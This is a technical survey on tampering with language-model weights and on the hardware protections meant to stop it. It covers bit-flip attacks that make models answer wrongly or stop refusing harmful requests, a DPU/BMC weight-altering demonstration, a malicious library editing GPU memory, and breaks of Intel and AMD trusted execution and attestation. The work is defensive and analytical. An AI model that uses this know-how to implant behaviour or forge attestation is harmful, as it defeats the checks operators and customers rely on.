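Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, simulated bit flips in five language models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Their aim was to make the models answer wrongly in readable text. They compared their results with two earlier attacks: GenBFA, which tries to destroy a model's performance, and PrisonBreak, which tries to stop it refusing harmful requests. These are the results for the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 50 flips in each attack:

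| | Score on maths problems | Naturalness on reading questions (0–100) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.7% | 88.3 | 19.5 |
| PrisonBreak | 60.1% | 84.5 | 33.1 |
| GenBFA | 0% | 0 | about 550,000 |
| SilentStriker | 7.6% | 68.2 | 60.4 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a lower score is better. The GenBFA attack made the model produce gibberish. After the SilentStriker attack, the model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii as the world's tallest mountain, which a user might take for an ordinary mistake.

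Other answers were less convincing. When asked for the boiling point of water, the altered model wrote that it was hoping for something like 0.7C or 1.2C. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the answers for naturalness, with instructions to ignore whether the text was correct or coherent, and even a meaningless sentence could score between 60 and 80.

SilentStriker suppresses correct answers but doesn't control which wrong answers the model gives instead. It is stealthy only to someone who asks the model a few questions. Accuracy fell below 13% on every benchmark, so an operator who regularly ran a short test would notice at once.

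PrisonBreak comes closer to steering a model's behaviour. According to Xu and colleagues, flipping three bits in LLaMA-2-7B cut refusals by 86%, while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on harmless tasks. Testing the model with harmful requests should expose this change, which a test of general ability could easily miss.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, went further by choosing both the question and the false answer. In their example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States and still answers unrelated questions correctly. They report success with fewer than 50 bit flips on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, with little or no loss of performance elsewhere. A routine test would probably miss such a change unless it included the target question.

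Later research extends this work to other kinds of systems. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-stage tasks. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) covers bit flips that make mixture-of-experts models generate text endlessly. SilentStriker's tests did not include mixture-of-experts models.

### What simulated flips show

SilentStriker and TFL both assume an attacker who knows every weight and can use Rowhammer to flip chosen bits. SilentStriker considers phones and other small devices without ECC, while TFL assumes that the attacker shares a machine with the model.

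Real memory limits which bits an attacker can flip. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that about 0.05% of DDR4 cells, or one in 2,000, are vulnerable. If an attacker needs to flip 50 particular bits, the expected number already in vulnerable cells is 50/2,000, or 0.025. The attacker can try to move the weights so that all 50 bits land in vulnerable cells, but must also avoid too many unwanted flips nearby. A simulation therefore shows how sensitive a model is to small changes, but shows little about how easily another customer on the same machine could make them.

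The simulations are more realistic for an intruder who can already write to memory, because that intruder can change a particular set of 50 bits as easily as any other and is not limited to 50.

A cryptographic hash would detect any of these changes, however natural the altered model's answers seemed. Xu and colleagues argue that checking billions of weights for tampering takes too much computation. That may be true for a small device, but by the earlier estimate, a GPU could hash 70 GB in under a second.

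### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware security products, published a demonstration of tampering from outside the model's own software. Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, on the company's website, that Eclypsium partnered with NVIDIA on the work.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two results from the demonstration. In one, altered weights raised a model's estimate of how likely China was to invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

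Both are examples of steering, because the researchers chose the subject and the direction of the change. Two examples don't establish how reliably the method works or how well the altered models handled other questions. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) calls the increase in the Taiwan estimate significant but doesn't give a figure.

The attack needed a great deal of access. According to Kalaycı, the attacker must first control one of two components:

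- a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor
- a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely

The attack also requires certain protective settings to be off. The attacker can then use the DPU to read and change code and data in the machine's memory. Security software running on the server's main processor may not detect this, because the DPU and the BMC run their own software.

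Attackers could also target components other than these two. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. Eclypsium's report also suggests that a subtle change could bias a coding model towards insecure code, but Geller presents this as a possibility, not a result of the demonstration.

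According to 何, NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block these routes. This is consistent with the demonstration, which assumed that protective settings were off. Kalaycı reports that Eclypsium answered that such controls work only as well as operators configure and use them.

The disagreement is therefore about how many servers run with the protections on, and neither company's statement gives that number. The IOMMU is probably one of the protections NVIDIA means. If it is off by default, as Schneier on Security reported, at least some operators probably leave it off without deciding to.

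There is reason to take the demonstration seriously despite Eclypsium's commercial interest. According to Kalaycı, two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and found them credible. NVIDIA has little to gain from exaggerating a weakness in its own platform, although it announced a new security platform at about the same time.

### A malicious library and a vendor's detector

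A malicious library inside the serving process can alter a model's weights without control of the hardware. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, tested this attack for their employer Stealthium, which sells monitoring software for GPUs. They served a small language model with a handful of questions and answers, then imported a library that edited its weights in GPU memory. The model's answer to the same question then had a fundamentally different meaning, but the file on disk did not change.

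Malicious libraries reach AI servers. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite two Python packages that attackers compromised in 2026, LiteLLM in March and lightning in April. In both cases the malicious code stole credentials and did not edit weights.

Stealthium says it detected the edit in its laboratory and describes two methods. In the first, its sensor traces each piece of work sent to the GPU back to the Python code that requested it, so an operator can see that an unexpected library is using the GPU. The second detects the change to the weights and identifies the code responsible, but the company calls this ongoing research.

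The vendor tested its own product on a small model, against an edit that it made itself. The result is weak evidence of how well the sensor would work on a busy server, where many legitimate libraries send work to the GPU and an attacker may know about the sensor. Tracing GPU work to its source would still give an operator a lead on which code made the change, which a hash can't provide.

### Access and protection compared

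The experiments differ more in the access they assumed than in the size of the change:

| Experiment | Access assumed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | user account on the same machine, copy of the model, map of weak memory cells | pictures with a trigger go to a chosen class |
| Xu and colleagues | exact flips, copy of the model, no ECC | readable answers that are mostly wrong |
| Guo and colleagues | Rowhammer on the same machine, copy of the model | chosen false answer to a chosen question |
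| Eclypsium with NVIDIA | control of a DPU or BMC, protective settings off | advice or estimates shifted in a chosen direction |
| Stojaczyk and Tinoco | code inside the serving process | a changed answer |

Load-time checks of the files would have missed all of these changes. Attestation could have caught only the malicious library, and only if somebody had added it to a confidential VM's image after the image was approved, because the launch measurement would then no longer match.

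The other protections depend on how the change reached the memory:

| Change | ECC | Confidential computing | Runtime hash of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer flips in server memory | repairs isolated flips | makes precise changes very difficult | detects them while they last |
| Writes from a DPU or BMC | nothing | should block them | detects them if the attacker can't alter the checker |
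| Edit by a library in the serving process | nothing | nothing | detects it only if the reference is older than the edit |

Confidential computing makes precise bit flips difficult because a confidential VM's memory is encrypted in blocks of 16 bytes. Flipping one stored bit scrambles the whole block when the processor decrypts it. In a bfloat16 model, this replaces eight weights with random values, several of them probably very large, so the flip would be more likely to break the model than to change its behaviour in the way an attacker intended.

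None of these experiments tested whether confidential mode blocks writes from a DPU or BMC.

The library in Stealthium's test altered the weights before the model began answering questions. An operator who waited until the server was ready and then hashed GPU memory to get a reference would have recorded the altered weights as correct, and every later check would have passed. Computing the reference hash on a separate, trusted machine would avoid this.

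An attacker can change a model's answers in ways that even a perfect check of the weights would miss. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), lists adapters, system prompts and "runtime state" alongside weights as things an intruder can alter after verification. Rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, could change its answers. *BlockJack* (2026) concerns another target, the addresses a serving engine uses to find its cached data for each conversation. If an attacker redirected those addresses, the model could answer from the wrong data while a hash of its weights still matched.

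## Experiments that broke trusted execution environments

A confidential AI server relies on its main processor to keep the host out of the virtual machine (VM) and to sign the report that customers check. Since autumn 2025, research teams have broken one or both of these functions on Intel and AMD server processors. Some attacks need a small device inside the server, while others need only control of its software. None of the attacks described here broke into the GPU.

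### Attacks through the memory socket

The physical attacks use an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and can read or interfere with the data passing between them. The attacker usually also needs control of the server's operating system.

Battering RAM, an attack on DDR4 memory developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. Intel (2025) says the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX, Intel's older kind of trusted area, so it broke both secrecy and integrity. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (30 September 2025), which credits the Battering RAM team among others, says their method could also compromise the secrecy and integrity of AMD's confidential VMs.

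WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads memory traffic. It extracted an SGX attestation key using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes.

Both Intel results applied only to third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. Newer Xeons use DDR5 and support TDX, Intel's technology for confidential VMs. In October 2025 the WireTap researchers extended their work to these machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, again spent less than $1,000 on equipment, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

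The team recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine by observing a single signing operation. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so the attack did not depend on a missing security update. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from encryption software running inside a confidential VM. This broke the VM's confidentiality but did not expose AMD's own attestation key.

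### Why a leaked signing key matters most

A leaked attestation key does more damage than read or write access to one VM's memory, which compromises one server. Someone with the key can sign a report describing any state.

Modelwrap puts the root hash of the weights into the launch measurement. An operator with a leaked key could write an attestation report containing the correct root hash, sign it, and serve a different model from an unprotected machine. The customer would see a valid signature and the expected hash.

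Chuang and colleagues write that they can also use the key to sign forged reports on any CPU, not just the one it came from. An attacker could therefore buy one server, extract its key in private, and use that key to forge reports for other servers that have no device inside. Guards at the data centre where the model runs would not prevent this. If a key broker accepts evidence from any genuine Intel processor, a forged report could also make it release the key that decrypts the weights.

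### NVIDIA attestation from another computer

TEE.fail also defeated attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs by attacking the Intel CPU. The team presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so they did not need to extract a key from a GPU.

The attack worked because a GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. The customer relies on software inside the confidential VM to request the report from the GPU that will do the work. The evidence that this software is running is the CPU's report, which the team could forge.

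The researchers tested two applications built on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software inside TDX. One hosts programming notebooks and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection. An operator running a model this way could overwrite its weights in ordinary GPU memory at any time.

An attacker could exploit a related weakness without a leaked key from the legitimate server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for web connections. An attacker could divert a connection so that the client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying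 the attestation evidence to the connection, and none stopped the diversion.

### Memory encryption without freshness

The attacks on Intel and AMD memory exploit a published design choice. For data P stored at address a, the processor computes

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

where K is the secret key and C is what the memory chip holds. The same data at the same address always produces the same C until the key changes. Someone watching the memory bus can't decrypt C directly, but can recognise when a value comes back. If the attacker knows which values a program is likely to store, they can match the encrypted versions to them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

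The formula also has no term for when the data was written. Suppose address a first holds P₁ and the VM later replaces it with P₂. If an attacker makes the memory return the old C₁, the processor decrypts it to P₁ without an error. Server memory has no equivalent of the message count that protects the encrypted link between CPU and GPU.

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues exploited the missing check with a device that drops selected writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The attack works even if the victim's software has no bugs. On Intel TDX, the team used it to put a confidential VM into debug mode and forge attestation reports. The attacker needs control of the server as well as the device (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

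DDRop is also easier to hide than earlier DDR5 equipment, which was bulky and had to slow the memory down. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

A dropped write during a weight update could leave part of the old model in server memory. The VM would then copy a mixture of old and new weights to the GPU. Hashing the copy in GPU memory would reveal the mixture, unless the attacker had also taken over the checking program.

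Chip makers accepted this weakness to protect much more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, the earlier SGX design for personal computers had stronger guarantees but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server design aimed for 1 TB. A freshness check requires more storage and more work on each memory access. An 8-byte check value for every 64 bytes of data would take up about 125 GB on a server with 1 TB of data, not counting what the processor needs to track the latest version.

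Some newer Xeons offer an optional mode that adds an integrity check. Intel says this mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which make two addresses lead to the same place in memory. A check value stored beside the data does not by itself prevent replay, because an attacker can restore old data together with its old, matching value. Intel has told the TEE.fail team that it cannot change the encryption engine in current processors with a microcode update, so a full fix requires new hardware.

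### Attacks that need only software

Physical security does not stop an intruder who has taken over the host remotely. Several attacks published in 2026 broke AMD's confidential VMs from a compromised host, even though SEV-SNP is supposed to protect them in that situation.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, made the processor's security chip set up its protections incorrectly. They could then read and write anywhere in a victim VM's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD accepted this as a vulnerability, and its notice, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), lists firmware fixes for four lines of EPYC server processors. AMD released the fixes in November and December 2025, months before the attack became public. The notice mentions only a threat to integrity, but Schlüter and colleagues report that the attack also broke secrecy.

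FABRICKED targeted the internal network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. *BreakFAST* (2026) and *Mior* (September 2026) attacked the security chip through the same network. *Mior* again let a malicious hypervisor read and modify a confidential VM's memory or forge valid reports. Three attacks through this network suggest that fixing the flaws individually may not be enough.

A different flaw affects AMD processors with simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two programs at once. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) conclude that leaving this feature on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined what a host can learn from the hardware it shares with an Intel TDX VM. Their attack concerns secrecy, including that of private AI conversations, and is less relevant to altered weights.

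Customers can normally respond to a published flaw by refusing servers with old firmware, because an attestation report includes the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke that safeguard on EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. In simplified form, the processor derives the signing secret for firmware version v by repeatedly hashing a root secret R:

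$$S_v = H^{255-v}(R)$$

Deriving the secret for each newer firmware version takes one fewer hash, so a newer secret can't be computed from an older one without reversing the hash. But anyone who has R can compute the secret for every version. With full control of the host and its firmware storage, Shen and Qin extracted R using only software and could then forge reports for any firmware version.

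AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an earlier one called MilanLaunchy. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware from 2021 onward prevents MilanLaunchy. The reply is weak because an attacker who controls the host can reinstall older firmware. AMD relied on the report to reveal such a downgrade, but someone with R can make the report show the latest version. Customers can still protect themselves by refusing Milan processors.

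| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Published cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | device in the server | under €50 | secrecy, integrity |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | device in the server | under $1,000 | secrecy, attestation |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | device in the server, control of its software | under $1,000 | secrecy; attestation on Intel |
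| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | device in the server, control of its software | "low-cost" | integrity; attestation on TDX |
| FABRICKED, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | control of host software | no special hardware | secrecy, integrity, attestation |
| Mior, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | control of host software | no special hardware | secrecy, integrity, attestation |
| Shen and Qin, 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | control of host software and firmware | no special hardware | attestation |

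### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD say their products do not promise protection against interposer attacks. Intel says its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities" and did not plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. AMD does sometimes fix attacks outside its stated scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports a fix for a physical attack that it also describes as outside the threat model.

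The chip makers had published these limits before the attacks appeared. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, argues that TEE.fail and Battering RAM "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks.

Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator. The attestation report shows that the processor is genuine, but not where it is or who can open the server. In some blockchain networks, anyone with a valid report can join from anywhere, so the person with physical access may be the one the TEE is supposed to guard against.

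Both sides accept that somebody has to secure the building. Intel tells customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that customers have to trust the cloud provider for physical security, in addition to trusting the chip maker. The researchers have the stronger argument about marketing, since a promise of protection from the operator means little if the operator can defeat it with a $1,000 device. TEE.fail also used the kind of device that NVIDIA claims to cover in its guidance on Hopper and Blackwell.

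### A lab's own building and a rented data centre

For a lab that runs models in its own guarded building, the interposer attacks are mainly a risk from insiders. An outsider would have to get a device into a particular server, but a technician who already opens servers for repairs could install one in minutes. Access logs and inspections of the memory sockets address that risk more directly than attestation does.

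The lab also needs to restrict which processors its key broker trusts. Otherwise someone could extract a key from a server bought elsewhere and use it to request the lab's secrets. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved processors known to be in secure locations, which a lab that owns its machines can compile easily.

The lab's customers can't rely on a guarded building if they want proof that the lab itself hasn't altered the weights, because the lab controls the building. They would need an independent party to inspect the servers or vouch for them.

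In a rented data centre, the provider's staff have the physical access these attacks require. *TEE Anchor* reasonably argues that tightly guarded cloud facilities resist such attacks better. The lab can also ask the provider which processors it will use and reject evidence from any others, including evidence signed with keys extracted from machines elsewhere. But one of the provider's technicians could still attack an approved machine, so the lab depends on the provider's vetting, audits and contracts. If the software protections hold, confidential computing narrows the group the lab has to trust from everyone who controls the host software to those who can open the server.

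The software-only attacks cast doubt on that condition for both labs. A remote intruder who gains control of an unpatched AMD host may be able to write inside the confidential VM. The intruder could then change the weights in GPU memory and disable any checking program in the same VM.

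## What the protections cost in speed and capacity

Confidential computing can reduce an AI server's output by anywhere from about 1% to more than half, and much of that range comes from differences in serving software. ECC slows one widely tested workstation card by up to 10%, but it should cause almost no slowdown on data-centre GPUs with HBM.

Benchmarks mainly measure throughput and time to first token. Throughput is the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) that a server produces per second across all its users. With lower throughput, an operator needs more GPUs for the same load. Time to first token is how long a user waits between sending a request and seeing the answer begin.

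### Why the loss depends on what crosses the link

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic inside a GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. But language models lost 13% to 27% of their throughput in the paper's tests, mainly because of the encrypted connection between the main processor and the GPU.

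Bulk data moves slowly over that connection. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on a B200, because only one processor core at a time encrypted data for each GPU. Verma and Drean measured nearly 56 GB per second on a B300 without confidential mode. But the weights cross only once, when the server loads the model. After that, only a few kilobytes cross for each token.

The commands matter more while the model is answering. For each step, in which every active user gets one more token, the processor may send the GPU hundreds of small commands. On the B200, each one took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. The serving engine vLLM sent about 185 commands per step, so the expected delay is

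$$185 \times (15.7 - 3.45)\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.3\ \text{ms}$$

With eight requests at once, confidential mode increased the time per step from 4.51 ms to 6.79 ms. Encryption used only 0.5% of the processor's time, and nearly all the delay came from the number of commands.

This delay stays about the same when a step contains more arithmetic, so it takes up a smaller share of each step's time when the server handles many users or long prompts at once.

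The loss is much larger when weights have to keep crossing the link. *PipeLLM* (2024) tested OPT-66B, which needs about 132 GB at two bytes per weight, on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. The software had to keep moving parts of the model in and out, and confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88.2%.

The same bottleneck slows checks of the weights. Copying 70 GB back to the server for comparison, as SAVE would, takes about 6.5 seconds at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, compared with 1.1 seconds over an ordinary connection. Computing a hash on the GPU avoids this delay because only the short result has to be sent to the server.

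### Two studies of a single H100

The smallest slowdowns reported for an H100 come from *Confidential LLM Inference*, a September 2025 paper by researchers at ETH Zurich. They served Llama 2 7B using vLLM on an H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud, with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew.

Swiss public research money funded the work, and Intel contributed support and hardware. Intel could benefit from one of the paper's other conclusions, that small models can be cheaper to run on confidential Intel processors without a GPU, but it has no obvious reason to want a low figure for NVIDIA's GPU.

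*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on Google's cloud, where throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The authors work at Anonym, a Mozilla company, and name no outside funder.

They also report that the average time to first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%, but the server was badly overloaded in that test. It received ten Mistral requests per second, although in another test the same type of GPU completed only about 1.5 per second. Even without confidential mode, the average wait was 280 seconds. The increases therefore mostly reflect longer queues on a slower server, and are a poor guide to delays on a service with enough GPUs.

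The other test is more useful for planning. Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finished. In confidential mode, Qwen3 reached 0.84 requests per second with 32 in progress, and adding more did not increase the rate. Without confidential mode, it reached 0.97 requests per second with 32 in progress and 1.01 with 40.

With 32 requests in progress, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. Once both servers were full, the difference fell to 9.7%. An operator who tests only at light load could see long waits earlier than expected. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

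Model size alone may not explain why Qwen3 lost more than Mistral. Verma and Drean found the opposite pattern on a single H200, where an 8-billion-weight Llama model lost 8% of its throughput and a 70-billion-weight one lost 1%. One likely reason for Qwen3's larger loss is that Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion weights per token, fewer than Mistral does. It therefore does less arithmetic per token, so fixed delays take up a larger share of its time.

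### What better software recovers on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200 GPUs in one server, changing only the confidential settings between runs. They name no outside funder, but their employer's name, Confidential.ai, suggests a commercial interest in reporting low overhead.

In tests on a single GPU with the standard version of the serving engine SGLang, Qwen3-8B lost 34% to 39% of its throughput in confidential mode. Normally, the GPU starts the next step while the last token is still being copied to the CPU. In confidential mode, that small copy blocks the program that schedules the work, so the GPU has to wait and was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

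Four software changes recover most of the loss:

- **Recording commands:** the software records a whole sequence of commands as a CUDA graph and replays it with a single command. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without this and 1.04 times as long with it.
- **Copying tokens separately:** a separate worker program handles the returning token, so the scheduler doesn't have to wait. This cut the time per token from 8.68 ms to 5.63 ms, the same as without confidential mode.
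- **Using another timer:** SGLang uses timing tests to choose the fastest routines, and the usual GPU timer is unreliable in confidential mode.
- **Avoiding pinned memory:** this normally speeds up copying to the GPU, but the confidential VMs in the study don't support it.

With the changes in place, Qwen2.5-72B showed no measurable loss in one set of tests. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Asad and Grunseid summarise this as a fall from 35–39% to under 1%, but the 35–39% comes from a model one-ninth the size. The time saved per token is better evidence that the changes work.

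When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the links between them reduces performance, and these changes can't remove that loss. With MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, the tuned server lost about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, which exchange less data. The loss on eight GPUs reached 14.4% with 256-token answers, because reading the prompt sends a lot of data between GPUs and the short answers left little other work to offset it. Training at 16-bit precision lost 10% to 13%.

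Confidential mode doesn't increase power, but it can increase energy per token, so Asad and Grunseid's statement that it doesn't increase energy use is not always true. In the worst test of Qwen3-8B, power fell from 687 to 543 watts while throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, so each token took about 29% more energy. With Nemotron-3-Super-120B at the same load, throughput fell by only 1.7% and energy per token stayed about the same.

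### How the published results compare

NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on a B300 server using a patched version of SGLang. The company lists time to first token among its measures but gives no figures for it.

Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, found much larger losses on eight B300 GPUs with unpatched vLLM. Tinfoil serves its own models this way, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate, but they generally ran each inference test only once. In their tests, speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, roughly tripled the overhead on one GPU to about 70%.

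The largest single-GPU loss in the table comes from *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which used prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. The model it tested also stored its weights in 8 bits, which shortens each step and probably makes the fixed delays more noticeable.

| Study | GPUs | Model | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | one H100 | Llama 2 7B | vLLM, various batches and inputs | 4.4–7.5% |
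| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | overloaded server | 15.0%, 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | one H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | short prompts and answers | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen3-8B | standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | patched SGLang | about 0–6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | about 3% |
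| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | eight B300 | Kimi K2.6 | unpatched vLLM | 30–48% |

The studies used different models and loads, so the table can't be used to rank the GPUs. The low Blackwell figures all depend on patched software, so anyone quoting one should also give the serving engine's version.

### Turning a percentage into GPUs

In the study by Wang and colleagues, one H100 running Qwen3 produced 993.80 tokens per second normally and 820.31 in confidential mode. Suppose a service needs the full output of 100 ordinary GPUs. In confidential mode it needs

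$$\frac{100 \times 993.80}{820.31} \approx 121.1$$

or 122 whole GPUs. Throughput per GPU fell by 17.5%, but the number of GPUs rose by about 21%, because the added GPUs are slower too. The paper gives the loss as 21.1%, which is really the extra capacity needed.

If throughput falls by a fraction d, the operator needs 1/(1 − d) times as many GPUs to make up for it. Work that took 100 GPUs would need 104 after a 3% loss, and 164 after the 38.9% loss with standard SGLang. For a large operator, patching the software would be far cheaper than buying the extra GPUs.

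### What ECC costs

GPUHammer (Lin et al.) found that enabling ECC on the RTX A6000, the workstation card it attacked, slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. A language model serving one user spends most of its time reading weights, so its slowdown could be close to the loss of bandwidth.

Lin and colleagues also report on their website that ECC takes 6.25% of the card's memory, or 3 GB of 48 GB. A model that barely fits without ECC might not fit with it, and other models would have less room for users' conversations.

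The protection reduces the A6000's speed and capacity because the card keeps the check bits in its ordinary memory. The bits take up space, and reading them uses bandwidth that would otherwise be available for data.

HBM has dedicated storage for check bits. According to a company guide quoted in *Pascal (PNY P5000)*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, ECC took 6.25% of the memory and about 20% of the bandwidth on an older GPU without dedicated storage, while HBM2 allowed "overhead-free ECC protection". This is a manufacturer's description of HBM2, not a benchmark of current GPUs, but HBM4 also has dedicated check bits. The price of the memory includes that extra storage, so turning ECC off would probably save buyers little.

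Confidential mode takes up little GPU memory. On the B200, it reserves a fixed 700 MB, or about 0.4% of the usable 183 GB.

### Costs the benchmarks leave out

Most of these benchmarks start after the model has loaded. Yin and Wang found that loading took 34 times as long in confidential mode. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, copying data to the GPU slowed from 51.6 to 3.5 GB per second. At those speeds, copying 70 GB takes 20 seconds instead of 1.4. The delay hardly matters for a server that runs for days, but it matters for a service that often swaps models or starts new servers when demand rises.

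Attestation adds less delay. Schambach and colleagues found that attesting the processor and GPU together took an average of 1.16 seconds. They ran the verifier on the same machine and skipped some checks that didn't support their hardware, so a remote check would probably take longer.

Debugging also becomes harder. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tool stopped recording GPU activity and that the usual timer could return negative values. NVIDIA deliberately restricts both because detailed timings could leak secrets. Tools that trace commands on the CPU still worked, so a security sensor that looks for unexpected GPU work, such as Stealthium's, might still work but with less detail.

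On Blackwell, confidential mode turns off a feature that lets the switch between GPUs add up their partial results. The switch is outside the trusted area and can't read the encrypted data, so the GPUs have to add the results themselves. NVIDIA's benchmark may understate the resulting slowdown, because its comparison server also ran without an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs.

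According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, Hopper H100 GPUs in confidential-computing mode had to exchange data through the host at about 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second normally. NVIDIA also offers Protected PCIe, a mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers. NVIDIA says this mode gives full eight-GPU performance, but it leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted.

Communication between servers is harder still. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory, so data must pass through the main processors at both ends. Some large services process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, relying on fast transfers between the two. Sending updated weights to running servers would face the same bottleneck. The study did not measure either case.

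A newer standard called TDISP would let a confidential VM exchange encrypted data directly with a GPU or network card, without the bounce buffer. It needs hardware and driver support, which was not yet available on the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

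## What records from working systems show

Operators of large GPU clusters keep detailed error records because one faulty GPU can stop a job running on thousands. These records show how often GPU memory changes by accident. An operator would have to rule out accidental changes before suspecting tampering. Most public records come from AI training and from research supercomputers that run both scientific and machine-learning jobs. Few companies publish error rates for the GPUs that serve users, although these are often the same types of GPU.

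### Memory errors by GPU generation

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of the main stage of training. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. According to Ko and colleagues, uncorrectable errors in HBM3 memory caused 72 interruptions on the job's 16,384 H100s. That is an average of one every 18 hours, or about one per 295,000 GPU-hours.

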